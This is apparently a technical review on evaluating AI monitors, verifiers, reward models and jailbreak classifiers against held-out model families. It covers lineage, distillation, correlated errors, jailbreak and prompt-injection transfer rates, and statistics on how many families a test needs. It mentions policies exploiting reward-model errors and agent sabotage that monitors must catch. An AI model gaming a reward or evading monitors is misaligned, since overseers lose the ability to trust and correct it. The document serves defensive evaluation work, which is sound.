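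Since judges and policies all came from one family, a shared lineage evidently doesn't protect a policy from this kind of decline.

### Qwen reward models with a Gemma policy

A reward model from one family can still be useful for training a policy from another. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained models to decline to answer when an image is too ambiguous, for example when a user asks how to store unlabelled capsules. They built two reward models on the same small Qwen 3.5 model. One scores only the final response, while the other also scores the description of the image and the judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient. They used both to train a Qwen policy and a Gemma policy.

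The table shows how often each policy declined for the right reason on 931 ambiguous images.

| Policy | Before training | Final response scored | Each step scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48.7% | 48.3% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 55.4% | 63.6% |

The step-by-step reward model improved Qwen by 12.9 points and Gemma by 4.6. Both policies were first trained on 1,000 examples of the required format, so comparing the two reward models better isolates the effect of scoring steps. The step-by-step model's advantage over the other was 13 points for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. With one training run per policy, the drop from 59.0% to 55.4% could be chance.

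Having less room to improve on this measure can't fully explain Gemma's smaller gain. Under a different grading scheme, Gemma started lower than Qwen, declining on 12.1% of ambiguous images against Qwen's 21.8%. Training with the step-by-step reward model raised these figures to 38.8% for Gemma and 91.1% for Qwen. The smaller gain may come from the change of family, but Gemma is also larger and might have needed different training settings. Reddy and colleagues did not build a Gemma-based reward model, which would have helped separate these explanations.

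Dou, Liu and colleagues also report gains across families in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). They trained reward models on text from a wide range of models to recognise whether two texts came from the same model, then adjusted them with human rankings. Training with these reward models raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5% to 70.5%. But the reward models score a reply by comparing it with a reference answer, which probably makes them less dependent on lineage than a reward model that sees only the prompt and the reply.

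These results show that training can succeed when the reward model and the policy don't share a lineage. They don't contradict Malik and colleagues' finding that a shared lineage can help, because neither study compared related and unrelated reward models on the same policy.

### Which families to test on

The most important test for a verifier is on its own family, including the model it was built on, and the developer should report the false acceptance rate for that family separately. If the verifier will also check other families, each of those needs its own result. Good performance on its own family is no reason to skip testing on others, or vice versa. The developer also has to repeat the test after further reasoning training, since Lu and colleagues found that such training made Qwen models more lenient toward their own answers.

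A reward model needs the same tests if developers use it to choose among finished replies. If they use it for training, the policy is the most important model to test it on, even when the policy and the reward model are related. Testing on the policy's replies from before training isn't enough, since Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among those replies but still trained the policy poorly.

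Developers can get better evidence from a short trial run. At several points in training, they can collect new replies from the policy and have them scored without the reward model, either by people or against an answer key where one exists. If the reward keeps rising while these independent scores fall, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model that the earlier tests missed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that learned reward models need updates as the policy improves. Each update calls for another test on the policy's current replies.

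A trial run can also help a developer choose between a highly rated public reward model and a new one built on the policy's own lineage. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of the best reward model rather than using the model itself. A developer who follows this advice can't rely on the public model's benchmark score, because the new reward model has a different base and may make different errors.

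## How separate are two model families?

Model families with different names are often linked. Developers build on each other's weights, train on the output of rival models and use the same public data. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. A held-out family tests generalisation only as far as it differs from the families used in training, so developers need to check for these links before they rely on the result.

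### Shared weights under different names

Two models are most closely related when they start from the same weights. A company can download another company's open model, train it further and release it under a new name. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that uses two models' weights to check whether they come from separate training runs. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. A developer who trained a monitor on Llama transcripts and held out Miqu as a Mistral model would have tested the monitor on a model derived from Llama.

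Many companies keep their models' weights private, so outsiders can only compare answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 350 models. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97%. Such close agreement suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one.

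*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison more formally by testing whether one model's outputs on random prompts match a suspected parent's more often than they match those of unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) provides exact tests of independence, but they require the original model's training data, which developers may not want to disclose.

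### Learning from another model's output

*Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. Developers routinely use it to make small versions of large models, but it can also connect models from different companies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

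Yan and colleagues trained the OwlSight monitor on DeepSeek models' reasoning and tested it on Moonshot's Kimi. If both companies trained their models on Claude's output, the training and held-out families share a teacher model, which could affect the test. Nobody has measured how much that helped the monitor.

Tests of weights can't detect distillation, because a distilled model has its own line of weights even if it behaves like its teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a score that perfectly separated a model's altered descendants from both independent models and distilled ones.

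Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how much closer distillation brings two models. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations. Their similarity score compares the two sets of neighbours:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

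Here $G_1$ is the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in the first model, and $G_2$ is the corresponding set for the second model. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on Gemma 2 27B's replies to harmless instructions, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the number of neighbours the two models shared rose from about 44 to about 59 of each prompt's 100, on average. The scores for two other pairs of models from different families rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

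### Common training data

Shared pretraining data may matter much less than shared weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the two effects using 150 small models. They took three models pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets, and safety-trained each model twice on the same examples in a different order. They measured how often each safety-trained model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated these rates between models.

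| What two models share | Correlation, corrected for sampling noise |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a training run raised the correlation more than five times as much as sharing the data did. Even repeating a run from the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844. The choice of data affected how often a model failed more than it affected which prompts the model failed on.

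The correlation of 0.779 between models that share neither makes them look more alike than they are, because some jailbreaks are strong against every model and every model easily refuses some requests. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each jailbreak template and each request on a subset of the prompts, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs on the same data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

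These models have only 1 billion parameters and share an architecture and training recipe, so they differ less than commercial families do. The study measures refusals, which may not follow the same pattern as writing style or sabotage.

Synthetic safety data is the least understood link between model families. Developers often use the same few models to write or label it. GLiGuard's developers, for example, used GPT-4.1. Chang and colleagues' models all learned to refuse partly from WildGuardMix, a public dataset whose training portion was also used to train GLiGuard. A classifier and the models it protects can therefore share safety data even if their developers have never worked together.

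When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data with other public collections, the gap between shared and separate runs hardly changed (0.178 against 0.175), which shows that the gap doesn't depend on one collection. But both models in every pair still had the same safety data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much sharing that data makes models alike. Researchers could measure this by training copies of one base model on different collections and comparing the results.

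### Measuring shared mistakes with CAPA

Developers can also measure similarity without knowing where it comes from. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced *CAPA*, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to correct for this. If every question has $k$ options and each model gives a single answer, then

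$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree if they were independent and, when wrong, chose at random among the wrong options. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected, and 1 means they always agree.

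Here are three invented pairs of models, each tested on 100 questions with four options:

| Pair | Accuracy of each model | Both right | Same wrong answer | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 70 | 9 | 79% | 65.3% | 0.39 |
| Q | 80% | 70 | 2 | 72% | 65.3% | 0.19 |
| R | 95% | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90.3% | −0.03 |

The models in pair R agree most often, but the pair has the lowest CAPA because their accuracy alone explains the agreement. In pairs P and Q, both models are wrong on the same 10 questions. The models in P usually choose the same wrong option, so P has a higher CAPA than Q.

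The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, then averages over the questions to get $c_{\text{obs}}$. It also replaces each model's accuracy with that model's average probability on the correct option. This captures differences in confidence that can't be seen from a single answer.

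Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour similar models. Nine models marked written answers by 39 models as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's marks for a model and its CAPA with that model averaged 0.84. Better models might both earn higher marks and resemble the judge more, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. As with the verifiers that Lu and colleagues tested, a judge from a different developer isn't necessarily impartial.

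Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models had higher CAPA, meaning their mistakes were more alike. The comparison doesn't establish the cause, and it covers only multiple-choice questions.

### Does another family make different mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

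Sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing an architecture added 8 points on the second leaderboard, where the researchers had that information. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

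Other shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers. In one case, all four models answered D to a question whose official answer was B. One of the study's comparisons had only 12 shared wrong answers, so it can't establish how common such overlap is.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, challenge the assumption that a second family provides much protection. They examined how often two models both accept the same false claim:

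$$\text{false agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If two models from one family each accept 15% of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36, they both accept 6.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family, with a $\rho$ of 0.26, lowers that figure to 5.6%. But if the replacement accepts 20% of false claims, the figure is 6.7%, which removes almost all the benefit.

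Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to read verdicts from the activations of 15 models in five families. With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

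These findings matter most for verifiers, which are meant to catch mistakes. A monitor's performance also depends on how a model writes and acts. Sun and colleagues found that chatbots have recognisable styles, so two models can make similar mistakes and still write very differently. If a monitor is trained on one family, high CAPA with a second family therefore doesn't mean that the second family's transcripts will resemble the training data.

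### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Researchers have known since 2023 that some jailbreaks made for one model also work on others, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Recent measurements of how often this happens vary widely.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) and *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks against Qwen models and tried them on other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 2,679 successful prompt injections from a public competition and reran them on 15 models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) replayed jailbreaks between four generations of Google's Gemma.

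| Study | Attacks developed against | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 64% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 45% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Qwen2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b | 43% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44–81% |
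| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Mitra | One Gemma generation | Another Gemma generation | 1.4–7.9% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded on at least one model. Mitra replayed whole collections, in which 12% to 34% of the attacks had succeeded on the original model. Mitra also counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success would have overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

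The 64% for the larger Qwen model could reflect a family effect, or that model may be easier to attack than the Llama model. A fairer comparison keeps the target the same and changes the source of the attacks. On Claude Opus 4.5, attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time, while those that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition with 22 models, also found that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

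Angell and colleagues propose that jailbreaks transfer between models partly because the models have similar internal representations. They tested 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 models from three families and compared how well jailbreaks transferred between models with how similar the models' activations were. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. When they used distillation to make models from different families more similar, known jailbreaks transferred better, even though the training included no harmful replies from the teacher. This supports the view that similar representations cause some of the transfer.

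Similarity between two models can't fully explain why attacks transfer, because similarity is symmetric but attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on Qwen3 VL, but those that beat Qwen3 VL didn't work on Claude Opus 4.5. Angell and colleagues' other factor, attack strength, helps explain this, since only a strong attack can beat a robust model. The evidence from Claude Opus 4.5 comes from only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for another, which may have inflated transfer.

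Sometimes almost no attacks transfer between models. *APort Vault* (2026) took 2,809 attempts to make AI agents send unauthorised payments and replayed them on 14 models. Only 83 worked on any model, and none worked on more than five. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same data. The same jailbreak template was the most successful against both models in only 27% of pairs. Mitra's results show that attacks can fail to transfer even within one family.

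### Leave out the generator

Suppose a developer has 1,000 jailbreaks from a single program, half collected from attempts on Llama and half from attempts on Qwen. The developer trains a safety classifier on the Llama half and tests it on the Qwen half. If most of the jailbreaks work on both models, the two halves will contain the same kinds of prompt and perhaps many near-copies. The classifier reads only the prompts, so holding out the Qwen half would test it on almost nothing new.

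In the competition data, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all written by one participant, that covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. If a developer held out one target model, near-copies aimed at the other eight would remain in the training data, but holding out that participant would remove the whole group. In another group, similar attacks came from nine participants, so a developer also needs to search for near-copies across generators.

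Low transfer between models doesn't solve the problem, because the attacks on them can still be similar. Mitra used the same program and the same broad strategies against every Gemma generation. Few of the attacks worked on a second generation, but if a classifier were trained on attacks against one generation, attacks against the others would probably resemble its training data. This is because an attack's wording depends largely on the generator, even though its success depends on the target model.

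When testing a classifier that reads only prompts, developers should hold out the generator, the model that wrote those prompts. If a detector also reads replies or actions, its inputs depend on the target model too, so testing it on new attacks against a new model requires holding out both.

### Where to draw the boundaries

The best starting point for defining families is which model was built on which, because shared weights are the strongest link between models and the easiest to document. Developers should put a model in the same family as any model it was built on, even if the brands differ. Some models belong to two families. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was built on Qwen weights and trained on DeepSeek's output, so training a detector on its transcripts exposes the detector to both families.

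Researchers don't always group models into families by descent. Lu and colleagues counted base models and their post-trained versions as separate families because the two often behave very differently. That makes sense for studying the effect of training, but it would be too lenient for a held-out test, because a post-trained Llama would count as new to a detector trained on its base model.

Measured similarity can then reveal links that the documentation omits. The measure should match what the detector uses:

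| Detector | Useful measure of similarity |
|---|---|
| Verifier | CAPA on questions like those it will check |
| Monitor | How well a classifier can tell the two families' transcripts apart |
| Probe moved between models | Overlap of nearest neighbours in the activations |
| Classifier of users' prompts | Similarity of the attacks from different generators |

None of these measures has a universal cut-off, but known relatives provide a reference point. Suppose a verifier's developer finds that CAPA averages 0.45 among Qwen models and 0.20 between Qwen and Llama models of similar accuracy. If a model from a third company scores 0.43 with the Qwen models, the developer should treat it as a Qwen relative until there is evidence otherwise. Sun and colleagues' classifier could provide a similar reference point for a monitor, since it had much more trouble distinguishing between sizes of Qwen2.5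 than between different developers' models.

Similarity shouldn't replace descent altogether. The most capable models tend to make similar mistakes, so a rule based only on CAPA could merge all of them into one family and leave nothing to hold out. It could also separate two versions of one model if retraining had made them less alike. The safest rule is to group models by descent first, then merge groups that are as similar as known relatives, and report how similar the remaining groups are alongside the test result.

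## How should a held-out-family test be run, and how many families does it need?

In a sound test, the developer makes every choice that shapes the detector, including its prompt wording and threshold, without using the held-out family. The number of families needed depends on what the developer wants to claim. Three or four may be enough to expose a serious weakness. But after a test on seven, there is a one-in-eight chance that the next family will score below all of them, even if it is the same sort of model. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 families.

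### The procedure

Suppose a developer is building a monitor for sabotage and can collect transcripts from seven model families. The test would go as follows:

1. Group the models by descent, and merge groups that are as similar as known relatives. Put near-copies of a transcript in the same group, whichever model wrote them.
2. Collect good and bad cases of every behaviour from every family, using the same tasks and labelling rules.
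3. Write down the metrics, the target false-positive rate and the planned comparisons before seeing any results.
4. Set one family aside. Use nothing from it for training, for the prompt's wording or examples, for choosing between versions or for setting the threshold.
5. Choose the settings with an inner loop over the other six families. For each candidate setting, train on five families, test on the sixth and rotate. Take the setting with the best average and retrain with it on all six.
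6. Set the threshold on acceptable cases from the six families that the detector has not trained on. Then score the held-out family once.
7. Repeat from step 4 with each family in turn. Report recall, false-positive rate and AUROC for every family, along with the mean and the worst.

Collecting both good and bad cases from every family takes the most work. With seven families, four behaviours, and 100 good and 100 bad cases for each combination of family and behaviour, the developer needs 5,600 transcripts. Skipping this step would bring back the problem in Fomin's collection, where recognising the dataset often revealed the label. If a family rarely misbehaves, the developer can still use it to measure false positives, but should leave recall blank for that family.

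Pramod and colleagues found an easy way to make harmless transcripts that begin exactly like harmful ones. They cut each harmful transcript at three points and had the agent refuse to continue, which produced 1,644 of them. They did this only with Gemma, but a developer could do it with every family.

The agent software needs to vary too. King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, running in different software, and tested their detectors on attack families from the training data. Three of the four detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.84. The fourth, TabPFN, scored 0.662, although it had reached 0.874 on unfamiliar attack families in the original software. The estimate is rough, but they traced the drop to one feature, the number of temporary files. Claude's software writes these files in every session, while 57% of the new sessions had none.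 Holding out attack families could not have revealed this problem, because every session in the original collection used the same software.

Written plans matter because a detector can be scored in many ways and developers can always find a flattering score. *Escalate or Close* fixed three main comparisons before its first held-out run and labelled everything else exploratory. It also reserved 5% of its data for checks such as question wording, so that these never touched the test set. If a developer redesigns the monitor after seeing a recall of 0.52 on one family, that family has become tuning data, and only a new family can show whether the redesign worked.

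A low score may also mean that the family is hard for any detector. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar sources, recommends a control for this. The developer trains a second detector after replacing some of the training cases with an equal number from the held-out family, then compares the two detectors on the family's remaining cases. In one of the datasets, a model trained to find heads of wheat in images of European fields scored 49.6% on images of North American fields, and 63.3% when its training set included some North American images. The 13.7-point difference is due to unfamiliarity, and the remaining errors would probably have occurred anyway.

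### Why the tuning data can decide the result

Most detectors have settings that aren't learned in training, such as the layer a probe reads or the number of training steps. The validation data used to pick these settings can change which method looks best.

The clearest evidence comes from image recognition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they held out one domain at a time. They chose the settings by testing on new images from the training domains, by holding out each training domain in turn, or by testing on images from the test domain itself. The last is cheating, and they included it only for comparison.

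The table shows accuracy on held-out domains for standard training and for *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a method meant to train models to ignore cues that change between domains. In Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but the relationship differs between domains.

| Data used to choose settings | Standard, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Standard, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
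|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Inner leave-one-out loop | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A developer who adjusts a monitor's threshold or prompt after looking at the held-out family is tuning on the test data, which can make the monitor look better than it is. On Colored MNIST, for example, a researcher who tuned on the test domain would find that IRM beats standard training by 12 points, while one who tuned on the training domains would find no difference.

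The table also shows that the inner loop did worse than the simpler method, tuning on familiar domains. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, standard training averaged 69.5% with familiar domains and 68.7% with the inner loop. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for tuning leaves the inner loop a single domain to train on, which can't reveal which cues are stable. With seven model families, the inner loop would still train on five.

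Koh and colleagues found a modest advantage for tuning on unfamiliar sources. When they chose a tumour detector's settings using images from a hospital outside its training set, its accuracy averaged 70.3% on another unfamiliar hospital, compared with 65.8% when they used images from the training hospitals. Individual runs varied so much that part of this gain could be chance, and on five other datasets the choice changed the result by at most 1.2 points. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the best choice of validation data as an open problem.

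The case for the inner loop is strongest when the candidates score about the same on familiar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that, on the same tumour images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on an unfamiliar one. Fomin's four probes were also nearly indistinguishable in cross-validation. A developer who chose among such candidates by their scores on familiar data would be choosing almost at random. Either rule keeps the test valid if the developer commits to it in advance.

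The inner loops of a nested test can share detectors, which halves the number of training runs they need. A detector trained without Llama and Qwen can be used both when Llama is the held-out family and when Qwen is. Seven families form 21 pairs, so comparing 20 candidate settings takes $21 \times 20 = 420$ runs, instead of the $7 \times 6 \times 20 = 840$ needed without sharing. The final detectors take seven more. For a linear probe, this many runs takes very little compute. A developer who is retraining a large language model could compare three settings instead, which takes 63 runs plus the final seven.

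### Seven families or 7,000 cases?

One held-out family is not enough, because results can differ greatly between unfamiliar sources. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a tumour classifier that was 96.6% accurate on data from familiar hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on data from two unfamiliar hospitals that played no part in choosing the model.

Suppose the sabotage monitor gets these results on 1,000 bad cases from each of the seven families:

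| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The mean is 0.849. If the developer treats the 7,000 cases as independent, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

$$0.849 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.849 \times 0.151}{7000}} = 0.849 \pm 0.008$$

or about 0.84 to 0.86. This interval is reasonable for a narrow claim, about new transcripts from the same seven families in equal proportions. It assumes that nothing varies except which transcripts the developer happened to collect.

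For a claim about model families in general, the seven families are the sample. Their recalls have a standard deviation of 0.149, and the multiplier for a sample of seven is 2.45 instead of 1.96:

$$0.849 \pm 2.45 \times \frac{0.149}{\sqrt{7}} = 0.849 \pm 0.138$$

The interval now runs from 0.71 to 0.99. It assumes the seven families are independent random draws from the population of families that matters, and that the average of seven such draws is roughly normally distributed. Family 7 makes the second assumption doubtful. The top of the interval is higher than every family's score, which suggests the true distribution is lopsided, with most families scoring well and a few badly.

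Real results show the same effect on a smaller scale. Han and colleagues' plain classifier caught an average of 93.7% of the machine-written text from the seven held-out families in MAGE. Treating the families as the sample gives an interval from about 88% to 99.6% for that average.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate uncertainty when test questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error that allows for the groups was three times as large as the one that ignores them. In the sabotage example, it is 13 times as large. Survey statisticians express this loss as a *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives as

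$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike the cases in one group are. With $m = 1000$ and $\rho \approx 0.17$, the design effect is about 174. The 7,000 cases therefore reveal as much about the mean over families as 40 independent cases would.

Collecting more transcripts from the same families barely helps. If the developer had used 100 bad cases per family instead of 1,000, the margin would have grown only from 0.138 to about 0.141. Doubling the number of families to 14, with the same spread, would cut the margin from 0.138 to 0.086. With a fixed budget, adding families usually helps more than adding cases of misbehaviour. However, measuring a false-positive rate near 1% takes thousands of acceptable cases.

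Standard formulas for grouped data can also be too optimistic when there are few groups. Miller's formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 0.75 to 0.95 here. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the normal minimum for such formulas, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Resampling whole groups, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does, doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer repeatedly samples seven families from the original seven, with repeats allowed, about a third of the samples will omit family 7.

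Small samples within a single family cause a different error. If a detector catches all 30 bad cases, the usual confidence-interval formula gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 89% to 100%. Small samples also make the worst family look worse than it is. If a detector's true recall is 90% on all seven families and each supplies 20 bad cases, the lowest measured recall will average about 80% by chance alone.

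Comparing two detectors takes fewer families than predicting how one will do on future families. Suppose a second monitor's recall is higher by 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3 and 3 points on the seven families. Each monitor's mean recall has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the developer knows little about how either will do on the next family. But the differences are consistent, and the same calculation gives the second monitor a lead of 1.3 to 3.0 points, so the developer can be fairly confident that it is better.

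### The chance that the next family is the worst

An interval for the mean doesn't show how poor performance might be on the next family. A simple argument based on ranks gives a partial answer without assuming a particular distribution.

Suppose a developer has tested a detector on $n$ families and will later use it on one more. The families are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, so that any of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the one that arrives last. One of them has the lowest recall. If there are no ties, the probability that this is the last one is

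$$P(\text{next family scores below all } n) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

After testing seven families, the probability is 1/8, or 12.5%. To lower it to 5%, the developer needs to test 19 families, so that $n + 1 = 20$.

The table also shows the chance that a test on $n$ families includes at least one bad family, which is $1 - 0.8^n$ if one family in five is bad.

| Families tested | Next family scores below all of them | Test includes at least one bad family |
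|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 49% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 14 | 6.7% | 96% |
| 19 | 5% | 99% |

So the developer of the sabotage monitor can say that the next family has a 12.5% chance of scoring below 0.52. By the same argument, it has a 25% chance of scoring below 0.84, the second-lowest result. The formula doesn't show how far below it might fall, and it covers only one measure at a time. The chance that the next family does worse than every tested family on either recall or false positives can be as high as $2/(n+1)$, and guaranteeing that this chance is at most 5% would take 39 families.

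The result is exact for one detector that has trained on none of the $n$ families. In leave-one-out testing it is an approximation, because each score comes from a different detector and the final detector trains on one more family than each of those did. The developer also has fewer than seven independent results if three of the seven families learned from the same teacher model.

Few developers will find 19 unrelated model families they can test, although 19 attack generators may be feasible. Most will have to publish results on fewer families and state the higher probability.

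### Testing on newer families

The order of the families matters when models keep improving. The next family will probably be more capable than those in the test, and it may reason at greater length or in a different style, or have trained on examples of monitoring. Its score could fall below all the earlier ones far more often than $1/(n+1)$ suggests.

*Escalate or Close* includes a rule for dismissing requests as harmless that is designed to dismiss at most 5% of attacks on average, provided new attacks are exchangeable with the known ones. The researchers don't assume that attacks from a held-out family meet this condition, so they measure how many the rule dismisses instead of relying on the 5% guarantee.

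Ordinary leave-one-out testing can hide a trend over time. When the left-out family is from 2024, the detector has trained on families from 2025 and 2026. A developer can avoid this by training only on older families and testing on newer ones. With seven families in order of release, the developer could train on the first three and test on the fourth, then train on the first four and test on the fifth, and so on. If recall falls with each step, the mean over all families overestimates recall on the next one.

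Detectors of AI-generated images show how large the trend can be. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) sorted image generators by release date. A detector trained on generated images had an AUROC of 0.992 on generators from 2022 or earlier and 0.788 on those from 2026. The AUROC of another method, which needs no generated images for training, fell only from 0.993 to 0.924. A developer who tested only on the older generators would see no reason to prefer either method. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023) had already found that detectors do better than chance on later generators but get worse over time, and that their thresholds need adjusting.

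Detectors don't always do much worse on text newer than their training data. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested prompted language models as detectors of AI-written text on 1,000 news articles published after all the detectors were released. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2% of the articles labelled AI-written and 1.8% of those labelled human-written. The labels came from another detector, Pangram, so these figures measure agreement between detectors. Two of the models also identified who wrote 200 stories newer than their training data about as well as they did for older fiction.

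Detectors can also do better on newer generators. In *LLMTrace* (2025), the F1 score of one detector of AI-written text rose by 0.109 per year of generator release date. This is probably because the old generators in the test were mostly small open models, which were rare in the training data, while the new ones resembled the models that had supplied much of that data. To isolate the effect of age, developers would have to compare old and new models of similar size and openness.

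They also need older families in the same test. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for detecting AI-generated images, puts most of its older generators in the training set and newer ones in the test set, but includes five generators in both. If a detector does badly on all the test images, including those from the five familiar generators, the cause is probably something other than unfamiliarity.

Newer acceptable cases also matter. In *Escalate or Close*, training on attacks from 2015 to 2024 appeared to help detectors catch attacks from 2025 and 2026. But the detectors also flagged at least half of the harmless copies of recent attack requests, so much of the apparent gain came from recognising what such requests look like.

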